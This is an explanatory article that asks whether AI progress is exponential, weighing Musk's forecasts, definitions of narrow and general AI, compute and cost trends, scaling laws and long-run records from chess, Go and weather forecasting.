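# Is AI progress exponential? The evidence, and the difference between narrow and general AI

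## What the claim says: exponential growth, narrow AI and general AI

The claim that progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is exponential means that AI improves by a constant factor in each equal period, so each year's gain is larger than the last. People who make the claim usually have general AI in mind, meaning systems that match people across most cognitive tasks. They contrast it with narrow AI, which is built for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess. Exponential growth was already familiar in computing from Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's extrapolations from it.

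An early and widely copied version of the claim comes from Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX. In November 2014, Edge.org published *The Myth Of AI*, a talk in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that fear of intelligent machines treats an engineering subject as something close to a religion (Lanier, 2014). In a comment that appeared under the talk and soon vanished, Musk wrote that AI was advancing "at a pace close to exponential" and added that he was "not referring to narrow AI". He placed the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or "10 years at most". According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*, his spokespeople confirmed to reporters that the words were his but said he had meant them as a private email to Edge's founder. The surviving copies differ slightly. SlashGear's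 *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* has "artificial general intelligence" where others have "artificial intelligence", but the remark about narrow AI makes it clear in both versions that Musk meant general AI.

Musk gave no figures. He wrote that readers without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind", the British AI laboratory that Google had recently bought, could have no idea how fast AI was progressing. He had this exposure as an early investor in the company, as TweakTown's *Elon Musk says the pace of progress is 'close to exponential'* noted. An investor may well see results before the public does, but outsiders could not check them, and nobody could calculate a growth rate from them.

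The two deadlines passed in November 2019 and November 2024. The forecast is worded too loosely to score, though one reader in the forum thread *Musk on AGI Timeframes* marked it as a failure. Musk forecast a risk without giving a probability, and a risk can be real even if the harm never happens. He also didn't define "seriously dangerous". One participant in the thread would have counted bots that eliminated a tenth of all jobs, or software that beat people at the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. Another replied that these were ordinary technological problems, which ordinary policy could handle. Even an undoubted catastrophe would not have shown whether progress had been exponential.

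Musk's later forecasts have firmer dates. In April 2024 he predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single person around the end of 2025. Marcus (2026) quotes this forecast in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* and judges that it did not come true. In January 2026 Musk told an audience at Davos that this might happen by the end of that year and "no later than next year", according to NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (2026). By late August he expected superhuman performance at anything digital by the end of 2027. Unlike his 2014 comment, the April 2024 remarks included a quantity, which was that computer hardware dedicated to AI was growing by a factor of ten a year or more. Anyone with the right records can test that figure, but it is a count of machines, and we can infer little from it about what the machines can do.

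People can worry about AI without believing that its progress is exponential. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, rejected the word "exponential" within days of Lanier's talk. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) pointed out that some areas of AI had moved quickly and others had not. Most areas other than computer chess lacked the performance data needed to plot any curve.

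### Exponential growth and its rivals

In everyday speech "exponential" often means little more than "very fast". In mathematics it describes a pattern, whatever the speed. A quantity Q grows exponentially if

Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^(t/T)

where Q₀ is its value at the start, t is the time elapsed and T is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. Savings that earn 1% a year grow exponentially, with a doubling time of about 70 years. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, exponential growth is a straight line.

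Linear growth adds a constant amount in each period. Logistic growth starts nearly exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling, which gives an S-shaped curve. In superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. All four types of growth start at 1 in the table.

| Growth | Rule in this example | After 2 periods | After 4 | After 6 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | adds 1 each period | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
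| Exponential | doubles each period | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Logistic | starts by nearly doubling each period; ceiling of 100 | 3.9 | 13.9 | 39.3 | 72.1 |
| Superexponential | first doubling takes one period, each later one 10% less time than the one before | 4.3 | 28.8 | 415 | about 39,700 |

The logistic example follows the formula

Q(t) = K / (1 + (K/Q₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/T))

with a ceiling K of 100. While Q is far below K the ceiling hardly matters, and after two periods the logistic and exponential values differ by only 3%. With noisy measurements an observer at that point could not tell them apart. By the eighth period the exponential quantity is more than three times the logistic one.

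In the superexponential example, the first doubling takes 1 period, the second 0.9, the third 0.81 and so on. These times add up to 10, so the formula reaches infinity after ten periods, which no physical quantity can do. A curve of this kind can describe a stretch of history, but real growth must eventually fall below it.

Any two readings of a growing quantity give a doubling time. If a quantity rises from 10 to 80 in 18 months, it has doubled three times, so the calculated doubling time is six months. This calculation assumes exponential growth but doesn't test for it, since a straight line or an S-curve could pass through the same two points. A test needs at least three readings, and in practice many more, spread over several doublings.

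### Why the claim needs a quantity with units

The claim "AI is growing exponentially" is incomplete unless it says what is being measured and on what scale. Suppose the longest task that the best model can finish doubles every year, from 1 hour to 2, 4 and then 8 hours. Task length is growing exponentially. The base-2 logarithm of task length, however, goes from 0 to 1, 2 and 3, which is linear growth, although the models are the same. Earthquake magnitude is a similar logarithmic scale, on which each step up represents a tenfold increase in ground motion.

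Changing the scale can also make progress look exponential when it didn't before. If successive models score 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5% on a test, their scores are levelling off, as they must, because no model can score more than 100%. But the number of questions per mistake doubles each time, from 5 to 10, 20 and 40. So one person can accurately report a plateau and another a steady doubling from the same results.

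It helps to measure progress in a unit that means something outside the graph. Eight hours of work is twice four hours, and a dollar or an arithmetic operation counts the same anywhere on the scale. Test scores don't work this way, because going from 90% to 95% may be far harder for a system than going from 20% to 25%, or it may be easier. Even hours call for some caution, since a task that takes a person twice as long is not necessarily twice as difficult.

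Intelligence has no agreed unit, but it can be defined as average success over an enormous range of tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes this approach and treats progress as a rise in an agent's hypothetical Legg–Hutter score, its expected performance across all computable tasks or some other very broad set. It also acknowledges that two agents with similar scores may have specialised in largely different tasks. Even an ideal single score can therefore rise without showing which abilities improved, or how many.

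### What counts as narrow and what counts as general

In 2014 there was very little general AI whose progress anyone could have measured. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) judges that every AI system in practical use was clearly narrow until very recently. It also offers a working test, which is that people usually have to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system after even a small change in its context or specification. Readers of Musk's comment disagreed even about DeepMind, his one example, because they classified it by different criteria. One called its work firmly grounded in narrow techniques such as machine learning. Another considered it general because of the range of problems its programs could learn to solve.

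The abbreviation AGI, for artificial general intelligence, has had several meanings. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, and to Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, who coined it independently in 2001. Legg uses it for machines that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The choice of definition affects whether current models count as AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds no agreed definition and reports a suggestion by Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI. She points to coding ability comparable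 to that of her company's top engineers. This is thin evidence of generality, because coding is only one family of tasks.

Some systems are between narrow AI and AGI in any of these senses. Toner (2026) observes that the first ChatGPT, in November 2022, fell short of human level in most ways but was clearly general in a way that earlier systems were not. Such a system is usually called a general-purpose model, meaning one trained system that people can use for many kinds of task, whether or not it counts as general AI. "Not narrow" is therefore a much lower bar than "general" in the human-level sense, and it is unclear from Musk's comment which he meant.

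### The "Levels of AGI" grid

A group led from Google DeepMind tried to bring order to these terms by separating how well a system performs from how widely it does so. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, the paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI", rate performance against adults who already have the relevant skill. Someone who cannot read English does not count in a comparison of English essays. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance. Leaving out a Level 0 for things that are not AI, such as calculators, the grid looks like this, with their own examples:

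| Performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini, as of 2023 |
| Level 2, Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | not yet achieved |
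| Level 3, Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
| Level 4, Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
| Level 5, Superhuman: better than everyone | Stockfish, AlphaFold | not yet achieved |

In the narrow column, Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine of the 1990s, is at Level 4 and the modern chess engine Stockfish is at Level 5. Chess engines therefore rose a level in performance without becoming more general. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, is also at Level 5 because it does this one task better than the world's top scientists.

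A general-purpose model of 2026 is harder to place. The rating depends on the minimum performance over most tasks, so excelling in a few fields does not raise it. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd reviewed the evidence early in the year and chose "emerging". He wrote that current models were superhuman at reading and recalling text and expert at coding tasks of several hours, but worse than almost all people at managing projects of more than a couple of days and at learning from long experience. Legg, who helped to write the grid, gives even odds that "minimal AGI", an agent able to do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, will arrive by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. That implies he does not think it exists yet. On this evidence, the most defensible rating is Level 1 in the general column, with much higher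 marks on a subset of tasks, though Todd's list of gaps describes the models of early 2026 and becomes more dated with each new release.

A model's level also depends on the share of tasks it must be able to do, which nobody has fixed. Morris and colleagues expect this share to be very high but probably below 100%, and they decline to specify it or list the tasks. Elsewhere in the same paper, they write that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to deny it a level. Under that strict rule, a few persistent weaknesses would keep a model at Level 1 indefinitely, whereas the "most tasks" rule would let it move up. The comparison group also matters. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A model could beat that sample's median in law or medicine, for example, while remaining well below the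 median practitioner.

The grid has only two columns, "narrow" and "general", but if generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a threshold, it can increase one task at a time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, prefer a five-level scale of generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "Broad" column for systems that handle diverse and complex tasks across several domains. These finer divisions suit general-purpose models better because such models differ a good deal in breadth.

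No version of the grid can show exponential growth, because its levels are ranks, and the distance from Level 1 to Level 2 can't be compared with the distance from Level 2 to Level 3. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead uses percentages, scoring systems on ten cognitive domains, with 100% representing a well-educated adult. It gives GPT-4 (2023) 27% and GPT-5 (2025) 57%. The score roughly doubled, but it cannot double again because the scale ends at 100%. Task lengths and hardware counts can keep doubling for much longer, but a length measured only on coding tasks covers one field, and a hardware count doesn't measure ability. Judging each kind of evidence for exponential progress therefore requires knowing what quantity grew and how broad the measured ability was.

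## Computing power, efficiency and spending

The first real data for the claim of exponential progress came from computing hardware. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling period to about two years. The price of computation also fell exponentially. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that computation per dollar grew about 1.5x a year over six decades, which compounds to a factor of more than 30 billion.

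Ray Kurzweil built a broader theory on this record in his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns". He traced computing power per dollar back through transistors, vacuum tubes and relays to mechanical calculators, and argued that a new technology took over whenever an old one could no longer be improved much. He also argued that the growth rate itself was rising, which would mean growth was faster than exponential. But his charts tracked the price of arithmetic, so to predict machine intelligence he had to assume that once computers matched the brain's processing rate, software that matched its abilities would follow.

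OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) estimated training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, for well-known results since 2012. Where possible, it counted the operations in one pass through the network and multiplied by the number of passes. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips by chip speed and training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their top speed. The two methods gave similar estimates for AlexNet, the image classifier whose success in 2012 set off the boom in neural networks. Since 2012, the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years would have produced a 7-fold increase. For earlier results, from 1959 to 2012, compute had doubled roughly every two years.

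Training compute kept growing exponentially, but more slowly. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued within two months of OpenAI's estimate that experiments would soon become unaffordable if their compute kept doubling every 3.4 months. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, give a doubling time of five to six months between 2010 and 2024 for frontier models, the most capable of their time. Over eight years, doubling every 3.4 months produces about 800 times as much growth as a fivefold increase each year, which is a doubling about every five months.

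### How fast the inputs are growing now

The most regularly updated figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on AI development. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), as updated in November, and its separate analysis of data centres. Some entries are doubling times calculated from published growth rates, or the reverse.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
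|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5x | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training them | 3.5x | about 6.6 months |
| Computing power of the largest AI data centre, since August 2024 | about 3.3x | 7 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5x | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49x | 1.7 years |

The first row is fairly secure, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x from Epoch AI. It is also consistent with the other figures, since spending 3.5 times as much on chips that do 1.49 times as much per dollar buys about 5.2 times the computation. Most of the growth in training compute therefore comes from bigger budgets rather than better hardware. Price-performance has improved at close to its sixty-year average rate, but unevenly. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved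 to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

In 2024, Musk said AI hardware was growing 10x a year or more. By Epoch AI's count, quarterly additions of computing capacity grew about 6x in 2023 and have grown about 2.5x a year since. Musk was right that the growth was exponential, but his rate was too high even for 2023, the boom year after ChatGPT's release. There are hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

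The largest known data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with a capacity equal to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. In August 2024 the record was 80,000, according to Epoch AI. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site overtakes Hyperion, the record's doubling time will have lengthened from the recent seven months to about eleven.

If training runs grow 5x a year while the supply of new chips grows 2.5x, the share of that supply they use doubles each year. This can continue only while there is more computing power to claim, and most AI compute is still outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI expects that these laboratories may capture a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total chip production.

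Money is the other constraint. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5x a year for a decade. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that combined capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, which would mean they could no longer fund it entirely from their current business. In 2018 OpenAI's researchers wrote that "absolute limits remain far away", because the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing hardware of all kinds and the biggest training runs used only a few million dollars' worth. Capital spending on AI alone is now approaching a trillion dollars a year.

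### Efficiency and effective compute

Better algorithms let developers reach the same result with less computation. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The compute required fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7x a year.

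Later estimates of efficiency gains are higher and vary widely. *From AGI to ASI* adopts 3x a year for the past decade and also reports an estimate of about 6x for modern models. O'Neill and colleagues report that the smallest model able to solve a given difficult problem has been halving in size every three months, which is a 16-fold reduction a year, though model size is only one of the factors that determine how much compute is used. Some of the variation arises because researchers measure efficiency gains at a fixed level of performance on a particular task, and a different task or level gives a different rate.

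Effective compute combines the two trends by multiplying training compute by the gain from better algorithms. If compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year. A developer at the end of the year can train a model that would have taken 15 times the original compute with the original methods. The uncertainty about efficiency has large consequences over a few years:

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute per year, with compute growing 5x | After five years |
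|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 8.4x | about 42,000x |
| 3x | 15x | about 760,000x |
| 6x | 30x | about 24 million x |

*From AGI to ASI* estimates a more cautious 10x by multiplying 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and rounding down. Effective compute grows exponentially under all these estimates, but after five years the highest in the table is nearly 600 times the lowest. They are therefore of little use for predicting whether a particular amount of effective compute will be available by a particular date.

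### What scaling laws measure

The best-known experiments on how much ability extra compute adds measure a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. A model that always assigned the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

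Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a large set of models on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved. Their models ranged from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to 1.5 billion, leaving aside those that encode the vocabulary. The training data ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also varied the depth and width of the networks, which turned out to matter very little as long as the total number of parameters stayed the same. When model size and data were sufficient for the available compute, loss followed a power law:

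L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and the way the text is divided into tokens. Each multiplication of compute multiplies the loss by a fixed amount:

| Compute multiplied by | Loss multiplied by | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.966 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 0.891 | 10.9% |
| 100 | 0.794 | 20.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 29.2% |
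| about 1 million | 0.5 | 50% |

The returns are similarly modest when researchers increase only model size or only data. Each doubling lowers the loss by just a few percent, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). But the pattern held steadily over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and when Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books and Wikipedia, their loss on those texts fell roughly in step with their loss on web pages.

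Under this formula, if compute grows 5x a year, the loss falls by 7.7% a year and halves in about 8.6 years. If effective compute grows 15x a year, the loss falls by 12.7% a year and halves in about five years. Exponential growth in inputs can therefore produce an exponential decline in loss, since the loss falls by a constant percentage each year, but the loss takes far longer to halve than the inputs take to double.

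Even this slow exponential cannot last, since Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curve must flatten before loss reaches zero. Text is partly unpredictable, and no model can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built this floor into their formula:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

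N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, and the other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and finite training. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. As N and D grow, the penalties shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E.

To find the best balance between N and D, the team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and about 500 billion tokens. They estimated the balance in three ways. First they fixed the model sizes, varied the length of training and found the lowest loss for each amount of compute. Then they fixed nine compute budgets and looked for the best model size within each. Finally they fitted the formula above to all the results. All three methods gave nearly the same result, that model size and data should grow in about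 equal proportion. Ten times the compute would therefore call for roughly three times as much of each. For the same increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the data.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the model. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, which made shorter runs look worse than they needed to be. Hoffmann's team tested its own rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier model, had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, using about the same total compute. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests. Efficiency estimates try to capture gains like this one, which came entirely from using the same compute better.

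### The dispute over logarithmic returns

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the best-known summary of these results in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. The first is that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". The second is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and the third is that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". The first observation undercuts the usual form of the claim that AI progress is exponential, because if intelligence is the logarithm of resources and resources grow exponentially, intelligence grows linearly. In his account, explosive growth comes only in the value of that intelligence, for which the essay gives no measurements.

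The philosopher Toby Ord sees the same curves as evidence of steeply diminishing returns. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he notes that the usual charts plot compute on a logarithmic axis, so a straight line represents an enormous rise in compute. If accuracy is defined as the reciprocal of loss, a scaling exponent of 0.05 implies that the compute required rises as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists often treat a problem as tractable when the computation it requires grows as a power of its size, but the powers they have in mind rarely exceed three. Ord adds that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed without changing this relationship. Even when a good year of progress cuts the compute needed for a given accuracy to a third, the next improvement still takes many times more compute than the last.

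Ord's arithmetic is correct, but how bad the returns look depends on his choice of unit. Loss is a logarithm. Converting it back gives perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. In Ord's example, a millionfold increase in compute cuts loss from 6 to 3, which lowers perplexity from about 400 to about 20. The returns also look better when loss is measured from the lowest achievable value rather than from zero. If a perfect predictor would have a loss of 1.7, a model that improves from 2.0 to 1.9 has reduced its loss by only 5% but has removed a third of its avoidable error. None of these units is the natural one, and none of them measures what a user can do with the model.

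Ord points out that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3, and users noticed a leap each time. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, a 70-fold increase in compute lowers loss by only 19%, which Ord considers a poor return on so large an investment. But the leaps users noticed are also evidence that modest changes in loss can accompany changes in ability that people care about.

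Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, offer a mechanism for this. Many useful tasks consist of a long chain of steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never recovers from an error, then the number of steps it can complete with 50% success is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

H is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. This improvement of less than one percentage point would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

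The team tested long chains with a simple exercise. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers, then named one word each turn and asked for a running total of the matching numbers. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But the open models in this experiment had to answer without working through the problem first, and even the best of them fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer, and the advantage of size did not appear to shrink, although the team tested no more than four sizes from any one family. Models that reason before answering did far better. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, managed 432.

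This is good evidence that short tests can hide large gains, but it does not by itself show that progress is exponential. When accuracy is high, the length of a feasible task is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so doubling the length requires halving the error rate. If errors per step fell only as fast as loss does in the scaling law, ten times the compute would lengthen tasks by just 12%. Exponential growth in task length therefore requires errors on the steps that matter to fall much faster than the average error in predicting text. That is plausible, since much of the loss comes from arbitrary choices of wording that don't affect whether a sum is right. Sinha and colleagues also found that accuracy does not stay constant over a task, as the calculation assumes. Models without a reasoning phase made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, and making the models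 larger did not fix this.

A model's value may also jump when its capability crosses a threshold. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the possibility that a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. Logarithmic returns would then matter little to the buyer. The piece leaves open whether such thresholds are common.

A related defence is that if the value of the models grows as fast as their cost, the investment pays for itself however slowly the loss falls. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ben West pointed to graphs from OpenAI in which compute and revenue had both roughly tripled each year. Ord replied that higher revenue probably allowed the company to buy more compute, rather than more compute raising revenue. He also doubted that ten times the compute in one year would have brought in ten times the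 revenue. His objection is strong because revenue depends on prices, competition and the number of customers as well as the quality of the models, and a few years in which compute and revenue rose together are not enough to separate these influences.

*From AGI to ASI* leaves open whether exponential growth in effective compute produces exponential progress in capability. Progress would be linear if each equal step in capability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, exponential if capability grows in proportion to effective compute, and it could also fall anywhere in between. The scaling experiments do not settle the question, because they established how loss responds to compute, and no comparable law connects loss to ability across a wide range of tasks.

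### The falling price of a fixed capability

The price of reaching a fixed level of performance has a clearer trend. *From AGI to ASI* cites one study that found prices falling 5x to 10x a year since 2023 for fixed benchmark scores, and another that found an average of 13x across tests of reasoning, mathematics and science. Altman's tenfold figure is in the same range. Epoch AI reports rates from 9x to 900x a year depending on the level of performance chosen, so any single average is hard to rely on.

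Prices also reflect competition and how efficiently companies run their models, so they can fall faster than the underlying cost. *From AGI to ASI* assumes that the cost of computation alone falls by a factor of at least 4 each year. At 4x a year, a workload that needs $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Altman's example, a 150-fold drop in the price per token between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, is a looser measure because it compares two different models. The price per token can also mislead because models that reason at length use many more tokens on each task.

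Training a leading model, by contrast, is getting more expensive. At Epoch's rate of 3.5x a year, the cost rises 43-fold in three years. Over the same period, a tenfold annual fall in price would cut the cost of using today's level of ability from $1,000 to $1. Running the newest systems may also be getting more expensive. Ord has suggested that the cost of the longest tasks AI agents can complete is growing faster than the length of those tasks, though he concedes that the trend in his data is weak and noisy.

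Cheaper access can have large effects even if the best models stop improving, because many more people can afford to use existing models. But this is a different kind of progress from models gaining new abilities. It helps least in work that requires the best model, such as cyber-defence, where attackers can upgrade too.

### Inputs and ability

O'Neill and colleagues begin by stating that AI "is advancing exponentially" and support this with a chart comparing doubling times for technical performance, research and investment with Moore's law. Several of these trends are well documented, but investment could double even if the money were wasted. They also infer from a seven-month doubling in task difficulty that systems become "over three times more capable each year". This inference relies on a measure of output, which needs its own evidence, and they acknowledge that the trend may not extend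 to real-world tasks.

Growth in inputs such as computing power also doesn't show whether AI is becoming more general. OpenAI's 2018 chart showed a 300,000-fold increase in training compute from AlexNet, which classifies photographs, to AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go. Both are narrow systems. Epoch's series since 2020 follows language models, which people can use for many kinds of task. Training compute rose exponentially in both periods. The return on compute is easier to measure in narrow fields such as games and weather forecasting, where researchers can compare the compute used with a definite result, such as a rating or a forecast error.

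## Narrow systems and single tests

Some of the longest performance records in computing come from games and weather forecasting. Chess programs have had ratings since the 1960s, and US government forecasters have records of their temperature errors since the early 1970s. These records provide a baseline for testing the claim that general AI is progressing unusually fast.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a report for MIRI, collected competition results, rating lists and published records from areas chosen because improvement in them is easy to measure. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Go programs had gained about one stone (the unit of handicap in Go) a year over three decades. Better hardware seemed to account for roughly half of the gain in both games. The largest number anyone had split into its prime factors had grown by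 about 5.5 digits a year. Some programs for mixed integer programming, a method used in planning and scheduling, had roughly doubled in speed each year on the same hardware.

Mixed integer programming software is narrow, and its yearly doubling in speed is exponential progress in a natural unit, so exponential growth is not unique to general AI. But Grace warns that people had singled out mixed integer programming because it had improved so much. Selecting examples this way can mislead. Satisfiability solvers, which search for values that make a logical formula true, improved by 5% to 15% a year in regular competitions. Yet one of the problems that a researcher had picked to illustrate fast progress took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001.

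The chess figure looks linear because Elo is a logarithmic scale, like earthquake magnitude. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player who is 200 points ahead should score about 76% in a long match, and every additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A steady gain of 50 points a year therefore doubles the odds of beating a fixed opponent about every 2.4 years.

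### What ten times the computing power bought

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) matches performance records in five fields with the computing power used. It fits a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power, so the slope gives the gain from each tenfold increase.

| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from 10x the computing power | Variation explained | Data points |
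|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather | error in three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33°F less | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | match with the measured structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration | share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that succeed | 43 percentage points, after removing the trend over time | 85% | 33 |

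In each field, each time computing power grew by a given factor, performance improved by roughly the same amount. The average error in three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, while the forecasters' computing power grew by about 50% a year. That is an improvement of about a third of a degree for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, eliminating the remaining error would take about a billion times more computing power, even if the atmosphere were predictable enough to allow it.

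The structure of the problems explains much of this pattern. Every extra turn a chess program looks ahead multiplies the positions it has to examine. With ten possible moves each turn, looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and six turns means a million. In weather models, doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation.

The evidence is much better for some fields than for others. The chess data run from 1957 to 2019. For protein folding, Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers and found only five from which they could work out the computing power used. The oil estimate can't be right over the whole period. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which at 43 percentage points per tenfold increase would have added more than 200 points to a success rate that can't exceed 100%. The fit includes an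 offsetting decline of 14 points a year as the easier wells ran out, but over the whole period that decline would also total more than 100 points.

Computing power probably explains less of the progress than the "variation explained" column suggests. Algorithms improved over the same years, and a straight-line fit can't separate two causes that rise together. IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, but Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program would have matched him on a single 1994 PC. Grace's estimate that hardware contributed about half of the progress is noisy, but it fits this comparison better than the column does.

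Chess also shows how a short record can mislead. The rating lists that Grace collected show a large jump around 2008, when the program Deep Rybka 3 appeared, and then almost no progress until the lists end in 2013. Computer chess had not reached its limit, though someone who looked only at those last five years might have concluded that it had. By July 2021 the best program had a rating of 3,547, 665 points above the highest rating any person has held.

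### Why narrow records don't add up to general ability

Computer scientists once regarded chess as a good measure of AI, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. This made sense when the only strong chess players were people, who could also read, plan a journey and learn other games. Deep Blue reached the same standard by examining 200 million positions a second, an ability with no use outside chess.

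Progress in chess was a very poor guide to progress in Go, even though both are board games with fixed rules and nothing hidden from either player, so it could be even less useful for predicting progress in translation or medicine. In 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov in their match, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 19 years later. Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue.

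Many narrow records together don't show general ability. Suppose a list contains 100 tasks, and a different specialised program holds a superhuman record in each. Each program can do only 1% of the tasks, even though the list as a whole looks like complete mastery. A single model that was competent at 60 of the tasks would be far more general, even if it held no records. The list's length also depends partly on how many tasks researchers choose to work on.

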